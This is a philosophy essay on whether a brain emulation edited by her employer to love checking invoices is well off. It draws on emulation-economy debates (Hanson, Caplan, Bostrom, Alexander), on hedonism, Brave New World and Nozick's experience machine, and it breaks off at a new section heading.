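# Is a contented engineered worker well off? Hedonist, desire, objective-list and capability answers

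## Who is the contented engineered worker, and what does it mean to ask whether she is well off?

The contented engineered worker is an example from the philosophy of welfare, the study of what makes a life go well for the person living it. She has been altered, or created from the start, to love monotonous work and want little else. She is cheerful, does her job well, and would turn down a holiday. Something seems to have gone wrong with her, but it is hard to say what, because she has no complaint. Philosophers who agree on every fact about her can still disagree about whether she is well off, much as they do about ordinary lives.

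A brain emulation is a cleaner example of the contented engineered worker than a human being changed by conditioning, drugs or hypnosis. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think, feel and act as that person would. Because the model is stored as data, an engineer could in principle change what the emulated person enjoys without years of harsh training, and before she first wakes up.

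### What an emulation is, and how near anyone is to making one

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulation from emulation, terms people often use interchangeably. A simulation need only produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

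A brain emulation's report that it enjoys its work is better evidence of happiness than a chatbot's, because it comes from the same kind of process that produced such reports in the original person. If a firm trained a chatbot on the letters of a woman who loved her job, the chatbot's claims to love the job would be evidence about her letters. The emulation's report still isn't proof of enjoyment, and it becomes weaker evidence once somebody edits the emulation, because there is no biological brain to compare with the altered part.

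Nobody can yet emulate a human being, or even a fly. In Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Michał Januszewski and Viren Jain presented a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault denies that anyone has uploaded a fly and explains that such a map shows the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Zanichelli and colleagues find only proofs of concept for mice and humans, and the Allen Institute, one of whose scientists worked on that survey, says human emulation is probably a few decades off.

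Editing an emulation would require a further advance. *The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), forecasts an economy that runs largely on copied emulations, but assumes that people will understand brains too poorly to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. An edit that changed someone's likes and wants but left her memory and intelligence alone might or might not be among those tweaks. The thought experiment requires only that such an edit be conceivable, not that it be likely.

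It also needs emulations to be conscious and to matter morally, and neither point is settled. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave consciousness out of their survey, and Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, list moral status among the questions that a working emulation would raise. To have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, notes that many people take conscious experience, or at least experience that feels good or bad, to be enough for moral status, and that prominent theories trace consciousness to certain kinds of information processing. If one of these theories is right, an emulation that reproduces the processing of a conscious brain has about as strong a claim to consciousness as any machine could have. Sceptics such as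 John Searle deny that running the right program could ever be enough. Anyone who agrees with Searle can still follow the argument by supposing that emulations are conscious. The assumption matters because a worker without conscious experience would have no pleasure for a hedonist to count, and on many views could not be well or badly off.

### Mira

An accountant named Mira dies at forty-four, having left her brain to a company that scans brains. The scan would have killed her if she were still alive, because anatomists currently map a brain at the level of its synapses by fixing it chemically, slicing it and imaging the slices. The company builds an emulation from the scan and runs it. The emulation wakes with Mira's memories and habits, and answers to her name.

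She carries on much as before. She does the books for a firm that sells pumps, sings in a choir that meets in a virtual hall, sees two old friends, and is halfway through learning Portuguese. After three years the firm, which by then runs her on its own machines, alters her stored mind overnight. In the morning the altered worker, edited Mira, loves checking invoices. She compares each one with the purchase order and delivery note, looks at the quantities, prices, tax and bank details, passes or queries it, and moves on to the next with pleasure. She no longer wants leisure, friends or anything new. She remembers the choir and remembers liking it, much as a woman remembers a childhood passion for horses.

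Suppose instead that the firm never touched the running emulation. It took the original scan out of storage, made the same change to a copy, and then ran that copy for the first time. Apart from whatever the edit altered, the new emulation starts with the same memories and mental habits as the old one did, and their lives diverge from there. This is started Mira. She too remembers the choir, through the accountant's memories, but no running emulation ever wanted to go to choir practice and then stopped wanting to. Edited Mira lost something, or at least stopped caring about something she had, but it is much less clear that started Mira lost anything.

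The firm did not ask permission in either case. If Mira had volunteered for the edit, the argument about whether the firm wronged her would change, but the argument about her welfare might not.

Five stipulations hold in both cases:

- She enjoys the work and does not merely crave it. A smoker can reach for a cigarette that gives him nothing, and Mira is not like that. Her enjoyment also lasts, which is a real demand on the engineers: the most complete emulations on the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues propose would keep growing and pruning connections as a living brain does, and a brain that goes on learning can presumably also get bored.
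- She thinks clearly. She can follow an argument and weigh evidence, she knows that the firm edited her and why, and nobody has planted a false belief in her, such as that each invoice saves a life.
- The work is useful and harmless. She catches genuine mistakes and the occasional fraud, and the pumps are only pumps.
- She may leave. If she asked to stop, the firm would go on running her and let her live as she pleased, at no cost to her. She never asks.
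- There is no hidden suffering. No part of her is bored or grieving underneath the good cheer, and she has no pain that she feels and cannot report.

Each stipulation removes something that would make the question too easy. Nearly everyone would agree that Mira was badly off if a hidden part of her mind hated the work, and if the firm locked her in, the familiar complaints about forced labour would apply. Any unease that remains must be about something else. Bales makes similar stipulations about his artificial servants, who are joyous, free to leave and never do immoral work.

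A weakness of this method is that readers do not always manage to obey the stipulations. Someone who pictures Mira at her four-hundredth invoice of the day may be picturing his own boredom. If so, his verdict is about himself, and his strong reaction is weaker evidence than it feels. Bias toward a favourable verdict is also possible. A firm with invoices to clear has an incentive to believe that its workers are happy and free to leave, and any actual firm would find it hard to establish all five points. So a favourable verdict on Mira would apply to a real workforce only as far as the stipulations did.

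### What "well off" means

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. "Well-being", "a person's good" and "her interests" mean roughly the same thing. If the accountant had a sister who cared about Mira for Mira's own sake and had no stake in the pump firm, the sister would hope that Mira's welfare was high. This does not tell us what welfare consists in, and the sister may be quite wrong about that, but it helps to separate welfare from some things that people easily confuse with it.

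Mood is one of them. Mira is in an excellent mood at eleven on a Tuesday morning, but a mood is a state at a time, and welfare concerns how a life, or a long stretch of one, goes. Hedonists do think welfare is made up of pleasant and unpleasant moments, but that is a theory one can reject without contradicting oneself. If a man is in high spirits while his friends all secretly despise him, people can agree about his mood and still disagree about whether he is well off.

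Well-being is also separate from moral goodness. A nurse who ruins her health in an epidemic may live admirably and be much worse off for it, while a swindler who is never caught may benefit from the fraud. Usefulness is separate too. Mira saves the firm money, which is good for the firm, but it is a further claim that being useful is good for her.

The most important distinction in Mira's case is between how well her life goes and how others treat her. A lodger who secretly reads his landlady's diary every week and tells no one wrongs her, on most views, without making her life go any worse. A bad back makes her life worse, though nobody has wronged her. So the firm might have wronged Mira by editing her without asking, even if her life afterwards goes very well, and proving that it wronged her would not show that she is badly off. People arguing about engineered workers move from either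 claim to the other, often within a single sentence about "exploitation".

In an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit sorted theories of welfare into three families, and later writers have largely kept his division. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, or what she would want under better conditions, such as fuller information. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach largely as an account of what a just society owes its members. It adds a different measure, a person's real opportunities to do and be things, whether or not she takes them.

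In most lives these measures rise and fall together, so people can get by without choosing between them. A woman with good friends usually enjoys their company, wants to keep them, and could have spent her evenings differently. The edit makes the measures diverge, because it leaves Mira with plenty of enjoyment and nearly every wish granted but takes away her friends, her singing and her Portuguese. She is still free to leave but has no inclination to, and it is debatable how much of an opportunity that freedom gives her.

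### Three comparisons

"Is she well off?" can mean whether her life is good for her on balance, whether it is better for her than her unedited life would have been, or whether it is better for her than never having existed. Even someone who had settled on a theory of welfare could not answer yes or no without knowing which question was meant.

Numbers can illustrate the difference, though nobody knows how to measure welfare this finely. Let zero stand for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Suppose that Mira's life after the edit scores 30, and that a life with the choir three evenings a week would have scored 50 over the same years. Her life is then good on balance, but 20 points worse than it would have been without the edit. A defender of the firm who cites only the 30 leaves out this loss, which is what a critic cares about.

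The second figure depends on what would have happened without the edit. Suppose the firm was never going to pay for choir evenings, and an unedited Mira would have checked invoices all day and loathed it, for a score of minus 10. Her edited life still scores 30, but the edit is now a gain of 40. This baseline is not far-fetched, since Hanson expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours a day. A firm can therefore make an edit look like a kindness by first making the alternative dreadful. An edit can also improve a person's life and still leave her badly off, as it would if it moved Mira from minus 20 to minus 5.

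For started Mira, the comparison with an unedited life is harder even to state. The firm could have run the same scan without the edit, and the person who woke up would have gone to choir practice. If being the same person only requires coming from the same scan with the same memories, that person would have been her, and we can ask whether she would have done better unedited. If it depends on which copy runs, or if such a thorough change of wants makes a new person, the singer would have been somebody else, and started Mira has no unedited life to compare with her own.

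The remaining comparison is with never existing, and it may not make sense. John Broome argued in *Ethics out of Economics* (1999) that it does not. If existing were better for Mira than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for her. But had she never existed, there would have been no Mira for it to be worse for. Parfit had already suggested that coming into existence can be good for a person even though it is not better for her than never existing. On his view, we can still ask whether started Mira's life is worth having, and the answer depends on what the life contains, without our having to assign a value to her never existing.

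## Would an economy of emulated workers produce minds that enjoy their work?

The likeliest motive for making an accountant love invoices is money. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, asked what competition would do to workers who could copy themselves, and *The Age of Em* gives a book-length answer. If he is right, most people in such an economy would like their work and do little else. That wouldn't make them well off, but workers somewhat like Mira would be common. Several of his critics accept much of the economics but expect a much worse outcome than workers like Mira.

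### Copying and wages

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of an emulated contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, and she will keep her own job, spouse and possessions while the copy starts from scratch. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, which for her depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. She therefore keeps agreeing to new copies, and the growing number of contract lawyers lowers the wage until it reaches the least she would accept. Most lawyers may refuse to be copied, but a few willing ones can supply the whole market, because their copies don't have to grow up or go to law school.

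In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said the wage would be the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations competing for the job. Suppose, with invented figures, that running an invoice checker costs 1,000 a month, that training her cost 200,000, split among 10,000 copies, and that the extra is 80 a month. Each copy owes 20 for training, once, and earns 1,080 a month after that. A human clerk who has to buy food and pay rent probably can't live on it. Hanson is less exact in the book, where he expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the hardware cost once emulations of a thousand different people compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks. He calls such workers poor,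 but they need not be hungry, dirty or ill.

If copying is this cheap, a firm has little reason to copy anyone but the best. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about a thousand people, whom he compares with billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Given time, a small advantage is enough to put someone among them. Suppose that two accountants each have a line of copies, and that in every round of business each line multiplies in proportion to its output. If one line checks 10% more invoices per unit of hardware, the ratio of its size to the other's rises by a factor of 1.1 each round, however fast the whole market grows. If the better line starts with 1% of the market, a ratio of 1 to 99, it will have half after n rounds, where 1.1ⁿ = 99. This gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48. Another 48 rounds would take the line to 99%. If its advantage were only 1%, reaching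 half would take about 462 rounds.

Forty-eight rounds may take too long to matter. Hanson expects the economy to double about once a month and the whole era to last a year or two in human time. If a round takes a month, the better line has only about 9% of the market after two years. But a firm that can test two checkers on the same invoices can immediately replace the slower one with copies of the faster one. Hanson made a similar point in 1994, when he predicted that lenders would seek out capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values" because they would be the most likely to repay. Buyers can select only for what they can measure, which includes the number of invoices checked but not enjoyment.

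### Choosing a mind and changing one

This argument holds even if nobody alters a mind. The pump firm could search a library of scans until it found an accountant who already loved invoices, and copy her. Nobody's wants would have changed, but there would be more people with her wants and fewer who wanted to be in a choir. Mira and the accountant could be equally cheerful and fast, but Mira's case is different because the firm turned a singer into someone who didn't care to sing.

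In his 1994 essay, Hanson did consider altering minds with crude techniques, equivalent to psychoactive drugs or even torture, which an experimenter could try repeatedly on the same stored mind. He didn't advocate this, and he suspected that human values already vary enough to make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it worked, someone would do it. In the book, he thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any large human capacity and more likely to become less inclined toward things like art, sex or parenting. Mira's edit is an extreme version of this weakening.

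Selection is limited to people who have been scanned, but editing can keep improving a mind after the best of them have been found. A reader commenting on one of Hanson's posts argued that no company would refuse a worker who did the same job with 10% less processing power. If the researchers who made the modification collected 5% of every copy's wages, the reader said, such research would be very profitable and many people would do it. This seems right, and it makes Hanson's guess that editing would be unnecessary look optimistic, because somebody would profit from edited minds even if the economy didn't need them.

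An owner could also get cheerful workers by choosing when to copy them. Hanson uses "spur" for a copy that is made at the start of a workday and retires or ends by its close, and he expects spurs to do most of the work. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes an emulation who takes a holiday every day while a thousand copies of her, made each morning, work for 24 hours before the company deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holiday and works eagerly, although about 99.9% of the company's emulations are working at any given moment. Unedited Mira, copied on the morning after a good choir practice, might happily check invoices until evening. If each copy counts as a separate person, though, that copy's whole life is one day of checking invoices.

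None of this shows that the workers enjoy themselves. Hanson's lawyer accepts copies whose lives she thinks worth living, and competition then favours whoever will accept the least. People accept hard lives for many reasons, such as fear of death or a sense of duty, so copies of a grim stoic could underbid copies of an enthusiast. In his book, Hanson infers that willing workers would be happy partly from the claim that productive people are happier. That claim is about people as they are now, and it may not hold for minds that an owner can adjust.

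### Which mood would an owner choose?

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) warns against imagining oneself in the emulated worker's place. He adds that we may learn little about her mood from her circumstances, because the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery could set it directly. In a competitive market, the owners of capital would choose whatever mood brought the highest return.

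Most people now are fairly happy, which gives some hope that the most productive mood for emulated workers would be a good one. Bostrom cites international surveys in which the average answer is 3.1 on a happiness scale from 1 to 4. Perhaps moderate happiness helps human minds to function and would continue to do so. He doesn't put much weight on this, since what helped hunter-gatherers on the savanna may not help an edited emulation in a virtual office. Cheerfulness may have evolved partly to show other people that one was healthy, popular and expecting to stay so. If so, people are more cheerful than efficiency requires, and an owner with no use for the signal could reduce it. Joyful people might also waste energy or have ideas that their employers don't want. For most jobs, the most productive attitude might be a sullen or anxious fixation on getting through the work without mistakes.

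Bostrom claims only that nobody knows this to be false. He also allows that the best mood for most jobs might be "joyful eagerness", in which case the emulation economy could be something like paradise. An anxious invoice checker, for example, may look twice at changed bank details that a happy one might accept on trust. But anxiety is tiring, and a frightened clerk may query everything to protect herself. It would take an experiment to find out, and the result might differ from one job to the next.

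The size of the difference matters as well as its direction. If anxious Mira checked 10% more invoices than happy Mira, a firm that insisted on happiness would be at a serious disadvantage. If she checked 1% more, the earlier arithmetic suggests that happy firms could survive for a long time, and a law requiring the happy version would reduce output only slightly. Competition would then have little effect on which version firms used, and the choice would depend more on whether owners cared about their workers' happiness.

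Bostrom also thinks that pleasure might eventually disappear. Pleasure and pain may not be the best way to motivate a complex artificial agent, and a later design might act on an explicit ranking of outcomes, with nothing that corresponds to either feeling. Owners might also modify emulations again and again, each time for profit, until the workers no longer resembled the people whose brains they came from and were no longer conscious. Contented workers like Mira would then be a stage in the development of workers that feel nothing.

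### Alexander and Hanson on minds with nothing but the task

Alexander expects the stripping down of minds to start early, with two tweaks in particular. The first is a stimulant effect like that of Adderall, which already focuses people on their work but whose chief drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An emulation has no body to damage, its owner can reload it from a backup if its mind goes wrong, and an engineer could apply the effect to some brain regions and not others. The second is control of the reward centre, the circuitry that makes things feel rewarding. Alexander argues that if the boss controlled it, the worker would be in a more abject condition than a slave. With both tweaks, she would never have or want a thought unrelated to her job.

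He finds it hard to see the value in such a life. He is unsure what it would mean for these workers to be conscious, since "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". At best, he says, generous use of the reward switch would make the world a weaker version of one in which somebody has converted everything into pleasure. He concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to an era in which everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day because employers selected people who feel that way. He still objects because of values that he calls provincial and arbitrary but would defend anyway.

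Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, with one argument about productivity and another about value. On productivity, he thinks Alexander underestimates how useful the rest of a mind is. Breaks make people more productive, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. People whose minds wander may neglect the task at hand but notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who look after their relationships and office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. So Hanson expects the typical emulation to be recognisably human and probably married, rather like the unedited Mira with her choir, but working longer hours.

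The point about breaks is weaker for emulations than it sounds. Alexander quotes figures from the book showing that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by about 1% per minute of rest, so an hour's work lowers it by about 6% and takes six minutes to recover from. But the owner of an emulation could delete the tired copy after an hour and start a rested one, and Hanson expects many spurs to last for about that long. The economy would then need rested copies but would rarely need them to take breaks. The point about wandering minds holds up better, even for checking invoices, because a checker whose thoughts drift to why the same supplier keeps changing its bank account is more likely to catch fraud.

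Whether work calls for relationships depends on the job. A reader of a later Hanson post objected that bank clerks kept up social relationships and cash machines don't, and that plenty of engineering consists of designing a part to a written specification. Friendship may add little to checking an invoice that arrives and leaves as a file. Hanson's reply seems strongest for managers and salespeople, and weakest for work like Mira's.

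Hanson accuses Alexander of seeing worth only in leisure. He finds this ironic because Alexander has a demanding full-time job, also writes long, careful essays, and is the sort of person an emulation economy would copy. Hanson says most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he doesn't believe we could find no value in hard-working emulations. But Alexander objected to a life with no thought outside the task, and his own working life, which includes seeing patients and writing essays on everything from pharmacology to futurism, is nothing like that. Mira, who has only the next invoice to think about, is harder for Hanson to defend, because the workaholics we admire usually have ambitions, rivals and ideas about what to do next.

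### Caplan on docility and threats

In June 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, criticised the book in a post on Econlib. He agreed that firms would choose a few people to copy, and asked why they wouldn't choose the most robot-like ones, humble workaholics with little personal life who would serve an employer without complaint. He also asked why owners wouldn't threaten their workers with pain, exhaustion or death. Caplan believes that emulations wouldn't be conscious, so in his view neither practice would hurt anybody. If they would be conscious, a worker who wants only to serve may be quite content, while a worker under threat would live in fear.

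In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied to the point about threats that research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical labour. Employers who want care, initiative or creativity mostly use other means, and nobody motivates the world's few hundred most productive people with pain. In the interview he had also given an economic reason to doubt that slavery would be common. An owner gains the difference between what a worker produces and what it costs to keep her, which is small when wages are near subsistence. With the invented figures above, the owner of a trained invoice checker who costs 1,000 a month to run saves at most 80 a month by not paying her.

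Caplan replied that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built the bomb quickly while working in fear of death. He also argued that owners in the past often mixed threats with rewards because an owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set the wrong quota. If he threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile, he has to kill nine-tenths of his workforce. Copies remove this difficulty because, as Caplan (2016) wrote in a later post, an owner could run a few dozen under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and hold every other copy to that standard on pain of torture.

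The argument fits Mira's job well, because invoice checking is routine and easy to score. But one successful bomb project is weak evidence about work in general, and the scientists may have had motives besides fear. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that owners would know as much as Caplan supposed. If a human owner checked on the workers once a day, fast emulations would experience three or four years between inspections. Emulated managers could watch more closely, but McCluskey expected them to sympathize with their staff, as human managers do.

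Caplan and Hanson also tried to settle the matter with an audit. Caplan thought that if he was right about docile slaves, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong, and Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan put the figure at 80%. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 63% from the same evaluations, and said that half of the remaining disagreements came from Caplan's picture of emulations as robot-like. He said that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots, and that he had found no research suggesting that robot-like workers, or tortured slaves, did best in modern jobs. When he asked for citations, Caplan pointed him to the economics of slavery. Hanson read some of it and found no support there for the claim that all emulations would be slaves. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, thought Hanson had read too quickly and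 got some of the history plainly wrong. Some of the history also counts against Hanson's view. In Overcoming Bias' *Self-Control Is Slavery*, he observed that factory-like methods could have raised farm output for centuries, and that it took slaves to put them into practice.

Hanson gave another reason to expect decent treatment in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*. The first scans would destroy the brain, he argued, so the first people scanned would either expect their emulations to live tolerably or be killed against their will. This argument doesn't cover Mira, the accountant, who was already dead when the company scanned her. Hanson himself suggested in his 1994 essay that many early emulations might come from people whose bodies had been frozen after death. And even if a volunteer's trust is well placed, it protects her first copy better than her ten-thousandth.

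### How much of this is economics?

The fall in wages is fairly standard economics. If anyone can produce more of something at a constant cost, its price falls towards that cost, and the same applies to workers whom anyone can copy. The argument depends on competitive markets and light regulation, and Hanson accepts that strong global limits on copying could prevent the fall, although enforcing them would take a great deal of surveillance. The argument doesn't depend on his forecast that the economy would double every month, which Caplan gives less than a one-in-a-million chance even if emulations arrive. Both agree that owners would look for the most productive combination of person, tweaks, training and working habits.

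Everyone is guessing about what that combination would feel like from the inside. Hanson's evidence comes from human workers, who can resign and whom no one can edit or restore from a backup. Alexander extrapolates from what drugs do to human brains. Bostrom says he is only offering possibilities. The most important guess may be about how much of a mind an engineer could remove before its work suffered. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping the intellect and removing the self-awareness, Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain that one could cut out to do this while the rest kept working. The reader replied that anyone able to emulate a brain would surely understand it much better than we do.

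In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson raised his estimate that the book would prove a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. His scenario no longer depends on emulations arriving before capable artificial intelligence. In the interview he had put human-level AI two to four centuries away, but AI has since advanced much faster than that. He now argues that emulations would keep many jobs even if other software came first. He thinks brains are highly integrated, while ordinary software consists of separable modules, and that matching brains at what they do best would take enormous investment. If he is right about that integration, it may also be difficult to remove Mira's love of singing without damaging something she uses at work. He offers to bet on the forecast at even odds, but the terms depend on emulations' share of world income and the book's usefulness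 as a guide, so he could win without anyone learning whether the workers enjoy their work.

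## Is the worker well off if pleasure is all that counts?

Suppose that cheerful checkers are the fastest, and that Mira enjoys her work as much as she seems to. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure and pain, would conclude that she is well off. Alex Gregory's handbook chapter *Hedonism* (2015) lists Epicurus, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill among the view's defenders.

A hedonist about welfare can still value things other than pleasure. She can think that a painting is beautiful when nobody sees it, or that people should keep promises even when it hurts. But she thinks such things make someone's life go better only through the pleasure they bring.

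### What pleasure is

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), treated pleasures as feelings that differ chiefly in strength and duration. Many philosophers have since doubted that there is a single feeling to measure. A good meal, a country walk and a piece of music can all be pleasant without seeming to share a sensation. In a workshop draft, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), Roger Crisp discusses a reply by Shelly Kagan, who compares pleasantness to volume. A bell and a car horn sound nothing alike, but we can still rank them by loudness. Crisp wasn't persuaded, because we can hear how loud two sounds are, but when he introspected, he could find no pleasantness that a meal and a sonata share.

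Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), treats pleasure as an attitude. A person can be pleased that it is raining, just as she can believe it, without feeling a warm glow. Mira is pleased that an invoice matches its delivery note, and on this account that attitude is what counts. Crisp's draft combines attitude and feeling. An enjoyable experience is one that the person wants, while she is having it, because of how it feels. She has to want it at the time, since someone can enjoy a whiff of perfume and be sickened by the thought of smelling it all afternoon. The published version, Crisp's *Hedonism reconsidered* (2006), returns to the older view that enjoyment has a feeling of its own.

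Mira feels good and is pleased with what she is doing, so she scores well on both Bentham's account and Feldman's. The two would disagree if the edit had gone wrong and given her only one of these. If she approved of every matching invoice but felt flat, Feldman could count her approval as pleasure and Bentham could not. If she had a pleasant glow all day but didn't care about it, Bentham could count the glow as pleasure and Feldman could not.

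### One day's sum

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a hedonist reasons. An hour that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant scores zero, and Mira is awake for sixteen hours a day both before and after the edit.

| | Hours | Pleasure per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: choir, friends, Portuguese | 6 | +3 | +18 |
| Before: ordinary bookkeeping | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Before: work she hates | 2 | −4 | −8 |
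| **Before, whole day** | **16** | | **+10** |
| **After: checking invoices** | **16** | **+2** | **+32** |

So edited Mira's day is good on balance, and 22 points better than her old one. Her best hours are worse than before, since nothing now gives her the +3 of a choir evening, but she comes out ahead because she has no bad or blank hours. Her old day averaged 0.625 an hour, so the edit would have left her worse off only if she enjoyed invoices less than that. Started Mira's day also scores +32. Her wants came from an edit, and no running emulation lost a choir, but neither fact changes the sum unless it changes how somebody feels.

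Different numbers could easily have reversed the result. If Mira's choir evenings had been worth +7 an hour, the old day would have totalled 34 and the edit would have been a loss. Such numbers might be less arbitrary if they were measured in the unit Crisp suggests, a minute of experience that someone prefers, with a given strength, to no experience. But the edit may also have changed how Mira reports her feelings, in which case her +2 would not mean what it did before.

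Adding up pleasure also lets quantity make up for almost anything. A year of Mira's old days comes to 3,650 points, and edited Mira passes that on her 115th day. If the firm deleted her in the fifth month, a hedonist would have to say she had done at least as well as if she had lived the whole year with her choir and friends.

But a hedonist has a complaint against the firm. The engineers could have made Mira love invoices and left her evenings as they were. She would have had six hours at +3 and ten at +2, for a total of 38. By removing her interest in everything else, they gained six more hours of work a day and lowered her total by 6 points. A hedonist would count edited Mira as well off, but less well off than the engineers could have made her.

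### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp uses a thought experiment to illustrate a problem with adding up pleasures. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you the life of Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath, but its life can be as long as you like. If Haydn averages +3 an hour and the oyster +0.01, the oyster's total pleasure equals Haydn's after 77 × 300 years, or 23,100 years, and exceeds it from then on. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart accepted a conclusion of this kind. Kraut (2024) uses the name "McTaggart's thesis" for the claim that such a creature, after perhaps thousands of years, will have had more well-being than the best human life of normal length.

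A hedonist can resist by denying that all pleasures add up in this way. Crisp imagines a woman who has enjoyed both iced lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*, and who says that no amount of lemonade would make up for losing the novel. The next section asks whether a hedonist may rank enjoyments by what people enjoy. Even if she may, this doesn't help with Crisp's other version of the case, which is much closer to Mira's. Here the angel also offers to alter your desires, so that you would know both kinds of pleasure, want the oyster's far more, and go on wanting it strongly throughout your life as an oyster. Crisp thinks the hedonist must accept that this oyster life could be better for you than Haydn's, but is not committed to saying so about people with the desires they actually have.

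Mira is a less serious problem for hedonism than the oyster is. The oyster's pleasure is so faint that it needs thousands of years to overtake Haydn, whereas Mira is ahead by the end of the first day. Someone who thinks that tiny pleasures never add up to a good life can still think that sixteen hours of solid enjoyment do. The firm can't reach the oyster's total by running ten thousand copies of her. If each copy is a separate person, their pleasures may add up to a better world, but they don't make any one copy's life longer or happier.

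### The contented castes of *Brave New World*

Many people who hear of workers designed to love their work think of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932). Its World State breeds human beings in bottles, in five castes from Alpha to Epsilon, and conditions each caste to like its lot. An Epsilon lift operator is enraptured for a moment when the doors open on the sunlit roof, then returns to his usual stupor as he goes back down. Anyone who feels low takes soma, a drug that relieves distress for a while. Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who govern the world, thinks the lower castes have all they could ask for, with seven and a half hours of easy work followed by soma, games, sex and films.

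A lot is wrong with this society besides the contentment. Technicians starve lower-caste embryos of oxygen so that they grow up stupid. Nurses give babies electric shocks to make them hate books and flowers. Soma eases distress but shortens life, and one character takes so much that it kills her. Mond keeps Shakespeare locked away and suppresses a scientific paper he admires. Nobody can leave their caste. Hedonists can object to several of these things, because shocks hurt, and a person too stupid to enjoy much may have long blank stretches like the lift operator's.

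Most of this list doesn't apply to Mira. She is as clever as she ever was, and she takes no drug, though a critic could say that one edit has done permanently what soma does for an evening. The firm hasn't banned Shakespeare, and she is free to leave. But somebody else shaped her tastes to fit a job, and that job is nearly all there is in her life. A reader who finds Mira as disturbing as the Epsilon must be reacting to one of those two things, or to the oxygen deprivation and shocks in the novel, which she never underwent. A hedonist thinks that neither of the two makes her life worse in itself.

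The best-known objector in the book is John, called the Savage, who grew up on a reservation outside the World State with a volume of Shakespeare. He tells Mond that he wants poetry, danger, freedom and goodness, and when Mond replies that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, he agrees. A hedonist can grant him that right and still hold that unhappiness is bad for him, just as people may have a right to smoke even if smoking is bad for them. John eventually hangs himself, and a hedonist would count his life among the worst in the novel. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted giving the Savage only two alternatives, an insane life in Utopia or a primitive one on the reservation. Mira has a third alternative, the life with both the invoices and the choir that scored 38, and even a strict hedonist would prefer it.

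### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the most famous argument against hedonism. Nozick imagined neuropsychologists stimulating your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. He expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He concluded that, besides having experiences, we want to actually do things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

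Unlike someone in the experience machine, Mira knows what she is and what the firm did to her, and although her office is virtual, the suppliers, errors and frauds are real. Nozick's objections about inaction and illusion therefore mostly don't apply to her. His worry about what kind of person one is applies better. He imagines a transformation machine that would turn you into whatever sort of person you wished to be, and doubts that anyone would use it and then happily plug into the experience machine. Mira went through something like that transformation, except that the firm chose what she would become.

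If Nozick's argument succeeds, hedonism is false and gives us no reason to think Mira is well off, though she could still be well off for some other reason. How strong the argument is depends on why people refuse the machine, and philosophers have tried to find out by experiment since 2010.

### What people choose, and why

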